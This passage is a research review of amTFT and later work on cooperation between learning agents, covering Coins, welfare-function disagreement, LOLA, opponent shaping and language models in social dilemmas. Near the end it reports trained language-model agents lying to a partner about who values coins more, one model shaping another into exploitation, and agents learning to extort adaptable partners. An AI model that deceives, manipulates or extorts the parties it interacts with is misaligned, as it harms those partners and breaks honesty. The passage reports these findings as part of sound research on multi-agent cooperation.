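In ordinary Pong, the simpler strategy is slightly better on all three measures. amTFT's score against itself is below the 0 that two perfect cooperators would get, perhaps because of false alarms. In Stastny and colleagues' own version of amTFT, long rollouts made the debit so variable that the agent falsely detected defection. They stopped using rollouts for the debit and instead compared only the immediate rewards of the actual and the cooperative action. This reduces the noise but misses any gain that comes later.

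In risky Pong, CCC fails because the agent's rewards look normal until its first loss, so it keeps cooperating. A defector scores ten points on average before that loss, and in about a third of cases the agent loses nothing over the first ten points. In a game of 1,000 steps, the partner does better by defecting (the incentive to cooperate is −5.7). With amTFT, the incentive is nearly the same as in ordinary Pong, because the partner's expected gain from trying to score is the same in both versions. But amTFT needs larger batches of rollouts to average out the rare losses, and it scores worse against itself than in ordinary Pong.

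Judging expected effects is therefore better when harm is rare, large or slow to appear, provided that the agent can see what its partner does and can predict the consequences. It also avoids punishing a partner for bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that rarely does. If someone picked the first die but rolled an uneven split, a CCC agent would treat them as a defector, while an agent that judges expected effects would look at the choice of die. The researchers note that people in the experiment relied heavily on the outcome.

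Judging a partner by outcomes works better than judging it by actions when actions are hidden, as in Fishery, or when the agent has no good simulator of the game from its current state. amTFT also ignores a partner that harms the agent without gaining anything, whereas a CCC agent will respond once the harm brings its total reward below the threshold. That response may not deter the partner, and Peysakhovich and Lerer offer no general guarantee against one that aims to destroy value. They expect that good agents will need to consider both actions and outcomes.

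### How far the evidence reaches

The tournaments used few kinds of partner. Most were pure cooperators, pure defectors or players with the same strategy as the agent, and all were trained in similar ways. None was designed to steal exactly as much as the threshold allowed. The learners in Coins are the main exception, so their result is stronger evidence than the tournament scores.

The games are also small. Coins is still a common test, and *VS-Bench* uses it with the same payoffs and 5 by 5 board to test current models. But in Coins the harm from each theft is easy to identify, and a designer can simulate the whole game with little compute. Success in Coins is therefore little evidence of how an agent would do in games where the players disagree about what counts as harm.

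Every match had two players. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) extends Coins to four, where amTFT would have trouble punishing only one player. The agent could keep a separate balance for each of the others, but its defecting policy takes coins of every colour. Punishing one defector would therefore also hurt the two innocent players, who would record the punishment as a defection. To avoid this, the agent would need a separate policy for each possible defector, one that takes only that player's coins.

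## Later work on disagreement about fairness and on partners that learn

amTFT measures a partner's conduct against one idea of cooperation, the policies that maximise the players' total payoff. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all such policies divide the total in the same way. Otherwise, they note, the players would also have to settle how to share the gains, a problem they leave aside. They add that a designer who cares about fairness could change the reward used to train the cooperative policies. But the two agents in a game may have different designers, who may choose different rewards.

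### Two ideas of cooperation

Suppose a game of Coins brings eight red coins and four blue ones. If each player collects only its own colour, red gets 8 points and blue gets 4, which is the highest possible total. A designer who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible would have blue take one of the red coins. Red would then collect seven coins but lose 2 points for the one blue took, so both players would get 5. Both players prefer either outcome to a free-for-all, where red would get about −2 and blue about 2.

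Suppose red's designer trains for the total and blue's designer for the worse-off player. If blue takes the disputed coin, red's agent records a gain from defection, and if red takes it, blue's agent does the same. In a longer game with the same mix of coins, each agent would eventually punish the other, although neither has tried to cheat.

A rule that ranks joint outcomes in this way is a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues study what happens when agents have different ones, and their simplest example is a repeated game with two moves, B and S:

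| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total payoff is higher if both play B (5 against 4), but the worse-off player does better if both play S (2 against 1). A third welfare function multiplies the two payoffs. Both outcomes score 4 on it, but a shared coin toss between them scores 4.5, because the expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5.

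If the two outcomes had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them with a shared coin toss would maximise the expected total payoff and treat the players equally, so every impartial welfare function would recommend it. The unequal game has no such obvious compromise. Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where reasonable welfare functions recommend different outcomes.

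amTFT fails in this game without punishing anyone. Player 1 aims for the highest total and plays B, while player 2 aims to help the worse-off player and plays S. Player 1's agent calculates that its partner got 0 when it could have had 1 by playing B, so the debit is −1. By the same reasoning, player 2's agent calculates a debit of −2. Neither sees a defection, and both go on getting 0.

### Testing agents with different welfare functions

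Stastny and colleagues tested such clashes with a version of amTFT that can train its cooperative policies on any welfare function. They used two functions, the total payoff and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality, and paired agents from separate training runs. These pairs usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins. In the two bargaining games, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions did much worse.

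One of these bargaining games is a modified version of Coins in which two coins appear at once. The players can collect the "Cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "Disagreement" coin. The players' combined reward is highest if they always go for the Cooperation coin. But an inequality-averse agent expects the player who gains less from the Cooperation coin to take a Disagreement coin now and then.

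The table gives the scores in this game, where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best outcome under at least one of the two welfare functions:

| | Partner: total payoff | Partner: less inequality | Partner: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement destroys most of the value in one direction (0.12) and very little in the other (0.92), probably because it matters which player holds which view. If the player favoured by the Cooperation coin cares only about the total payoff, it treats its partner's compensation as defection. If the favoured player dislikes inequality, it offers a concession its partner didn't ask for, so there is nothing to punish.

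The score of 0.12 may overstate how badly the original amTFT would have done, because this version punishes more harshly. The original switches to a selfish policy, while this one switches to a policy that minimises the partner's reward. In the modified Coins, the punishing agent waits instead of collecting anything, so both players get nothing.

Harsher punishment helps in unequal games, where a partner may prefer mutual defection to cooperation and selfish play would not deter that partner. But it also makes every false alarm more harmful, so removing the noisy long rollouts from the debit became more important. The researchers kept 20-step rollouts to set the length of punishment.

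### Accepting more than one welfare function

The last row and column of the table show agents that accept either welfare function. Such an agent starts with one function and, if it detects that its partner is following a different one, picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behavior that none of its accepted functions can explain. When one agent insists on the total and the other accepts either function, the score is 0.69, compared with 0.12 when two agents insist on different functions.

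A flexible agent, however, ends up following whichever welfare function its partner insists on. In the game with B and S, the two designers face the following choice, if two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either outcome:

| | Player 2 insists on S | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

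Each designer does best with an agent that insists if the other designer's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's insists. The designers therefore still have a bargaining problem, but now they bargain by choosing agents.

Cleverer agents cannot remove this problem entirely. Stastny and colleagues prove a limit on how well two unexploitable agents with different welfare functions can do. In this game, player 1 can get at most 2 from a partner that follows the S norm. If it could get more by sticking to its own norm, following the S norm would not be its best reply to that partner. By the same argument, player 2 can get at most 1 from a partner that follows the B norm. The two unexploitable agents therefore get at most (2, 1), which is worse than what they would get by agreeing on either norm. To do better, at least one of them must make itself exploitable.

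### Anticipating how a partner learns

So far, both agents have had fixed policies, but a partner may also change its policy from game to game, as the selfish learners did when they trained against amTFT in Coins. In September 2017, two months after the first version of the amTFT paper, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, a method for two agents that both learn. LOLA takes into account how one agent's behaviour changes what the other learns, an idea now known as opponent shaping.

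Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' policies. An ordinary selfish learner changes θ₁ to increase its own value V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step of its own,

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where η is the size of the step and the gradient ∇ gives the direction that increases the partner's value fastest. The agent then tries to increase its value after that step, which is approximately

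$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The added term is large when the partner is about to change in a way that benefits the agent. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can influence that change through its own policy.

Ordinary self-play leads to defection because neither learner gains anything immediate from reciprocating. A LOLA agent benefits from reciprocating because doing so pushes its partner's next learning step towards cooperation.

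Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, and ordinary learners 21%. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA's figure fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour, a more realistic setting.

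Foerster and colleagues describe amTFT as the closest work to their own method, LOLA, but object that amTFT's reciprocity is written into the algorithm, which limits its generality. In the final version of their paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich reply that LOLA is computationally demanding, has no known theoretical guarantees, and may produce strategies that are hard to explain to a human partner. They still find LOLA very promising and think explicit constructions such as amTFT complement it.

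Later research has dealt with part of this criticism. *LOQA* (2024), a paper on another successor to LOLA, reports that *stable opponent shaping*, a modification of LOLA, has strong convergence guarantees. These guarantee only that learning settles down, not that a partner cannot gain by cheating, which is what amTFT's theorem establishes.

LOLA also has a consistency problem, which *COLA* (2022) tries to fix. Each LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which it can shape without having to adapt in return. This assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents play each other.

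Learning does not resolve disagreements about fairness either. When Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents in the game with B and S, some pairs settled on one outcome and some on the other. Agents from different pairs then often failed to coordinate. Although LOLA has no explicit welfare function, each pair still acquired a norm that nobody had chosen during training.

### Learned reciprocity and tit-for-tat between learners

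Eccles and colleagues let the reciprocating agents learn alongside a selfish one. These imitators receive an extra reward for matching the selfish agent's niceness, so when it behaves badly, they soon do too. In a five-player game called Cleanup, apples stop growing when a river fills with waste, and cleaning the river earns no reward. Groups with one selfish learner and four imitators cleaned more and collected more apples than groups of five selfish learners. When copies of the trained selfish agent then played together without imitators, their contributions quickly fell, so cooperation depended on continued reciprocity.

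Cleanup also poses a problem for amTFT even if everyone wants to maximise the total payoff, because some players must clean while others eat, and the total does not determine who does which. The imitators avoid this problem by adapting to the others as they learn. But they evaluate their own conduct by the same learned measure as their partner's, which makes sense only if both have the same moves and payoffs, so they do not solve unequal games like the one with B and S.

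Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), keep tit-for-tat's explicit rule but apply it to how a partner learns. Their agent, *learning tit-for-tat*, learns a policy that maximises a welfare function and expects its partner to be learning one too. A move that looks selfish therefore need not count as defection, because early in training even a partner that is learning to cooperate will make such moves.

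The agent therefore runs a statistical test to compare how well two models explain the partner's recent actions. One model describes a cooperative learner that still explores at random, and the other can fit any behaviour. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent punishes its partner for one episode of 20 steps. It can also announce that it is punishing, so that its partner does not mistake the punishment for a new defection. Two amTFT agents have no such signal and can get stuck in a cycle of retaliation.

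In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, two such agents learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that runs the same test on itself and defects only when it expects to get away with it. Over long games, the exploiter ended up cooperating. Over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depended on how much evidence the agent needed before it punished:

| | Against its own kind | Against the most cautious agent's exploiter |
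|---|---|---|
| **Most cautious about punishing** | −1.11 | −1.41 |
| **Quickest to punish** | −1.28 | −0.91 |

The scores are the agent's average reward per step, with −1 for mutual cooperation. The cautious agent does better with other agents of its type but loses to an exploiter designed with knowledge of its test. Setting amTFT's threshold T involves the same trade-off between tolerating mistakes and tolerating exploitation, so the trade-off remains when both agents learn.

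### Language models in social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that language models still fall into defection when developers train them for their own reward, even though the models have absorbed human norms from their training. Ordinary selfish training made models from several families greedy in all three games the researchers tried.

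LOLA is impractical here because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage A¹ at step t. Advantage Alignment uses

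$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where A² is the partner's advantage, γ discounts older steps and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has done worse, training favours actions that hurt the partner. The rule thus rewards reciprocity without defining a cooperative or a defecting policy. It needs the partner's rewards during training, but the finished agent, unlike amTFT, can play without them.

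In one of their games, two players divide ten coins in each round after exchanging messages. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players learn who values them more only by talking. If the player who values the coins more always gets them, each player averages 50 a round. If both always demand everything, they average 27.5. The results were as follows, with the row agent's reward first:

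| | With its own kind | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the sum of rewards** | 49.9 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| **Trained with Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 to 30.0 |

The pattern resembles amTFT's results in Coins, where amTFT agents cooperated with each other a little less than pure cooperators did, but defectors exploited them far less. Piche and colleagues also effectively repeated Lerer and Peysakhovich's teaching experiment. A selfish learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. When trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, the selfish learner instead learned to lie about who valued the coins more and took the larger share.

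The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. The trained agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. The coin game does not raise the question of fairness, because each player has the more valuable claim equally often on average, so maximizing the total payoff also treats both players equally.

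Opponent shaping can also be used for exploitation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small language model to influence another that was learning to maximize its own reward. The shaping model updated only after its opponent had gone through five rounds of learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it came to earn 3.96 a round while its opponent earned 0.10, although the opponent could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. When the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, it led the same kind of opponent to cooperate. When they rewarded it with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while the opponent defected, much as amTFT's cooperative policy would without the threat of punishment.

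These results support using fixed rules in some settings. A partner can still look for gaps in amTFT's rule, but it cannot gradually teach the agent to accept a worse deal.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation from selfish training without any added term. Their agents played half of their Prisoner's Dilemma games against other learners and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. The agents did not know which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt.

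An agent that adapts in this way is open to *extortion*, in which a partner makes cooperating worthwhile for the agent but keeps the larger share of the gains. Weis and colleagues showed that new agents trained against an adaptable one learn to extort it. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The agents fell back into mutual defection if they trained only with one another or knew from the start whom they were facing.

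This qualifies the earlier finding that self-play does not produce reciprocity. Unlike untrained partners, some of the random strategies respond to how a partner behaves, so an agent has a reason to find out whether cooperating increases its reward. But the evidence comes only from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is a single move.

amTFT trains its cooperative policy on the sum of the players' rewards. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulation of companies that decide how much to invest in limiting climate change. In that simulation, training on summed rewards failed to find the best joint outcome with more than two players, while Advantage Alignment kept finding the same solution with up to ten. If this holds in other games, amTFT with many players could have trouble learning a cooperative policy in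 the first place.

### What later researchers took from amTFT

In 2019, Eccles and colleagues called amTFT the state of the art among approaches that plan ahead. They said it succeeded in Coins because it switches clearly between two policies, which makes the consequences of defection easy for a partner to learn. Stastny and colleagues built directly on the algorithm, and Clifton and Riché kept its combination of a cooperative policy, a test for defection and a limited punishment.

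Opponent-shaping research took up the same problem as amTFT and often used the same game, Coins. LOLA's first tests included Coins, but the language-model studies by Piche and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues use other games and do not cite the amTFT paper. Coins has been used more widely than the amTFT algorithm, probably because the game is easy to reuse, whereas a negotiation in natural language rarely meets all of amTFT's requirements.
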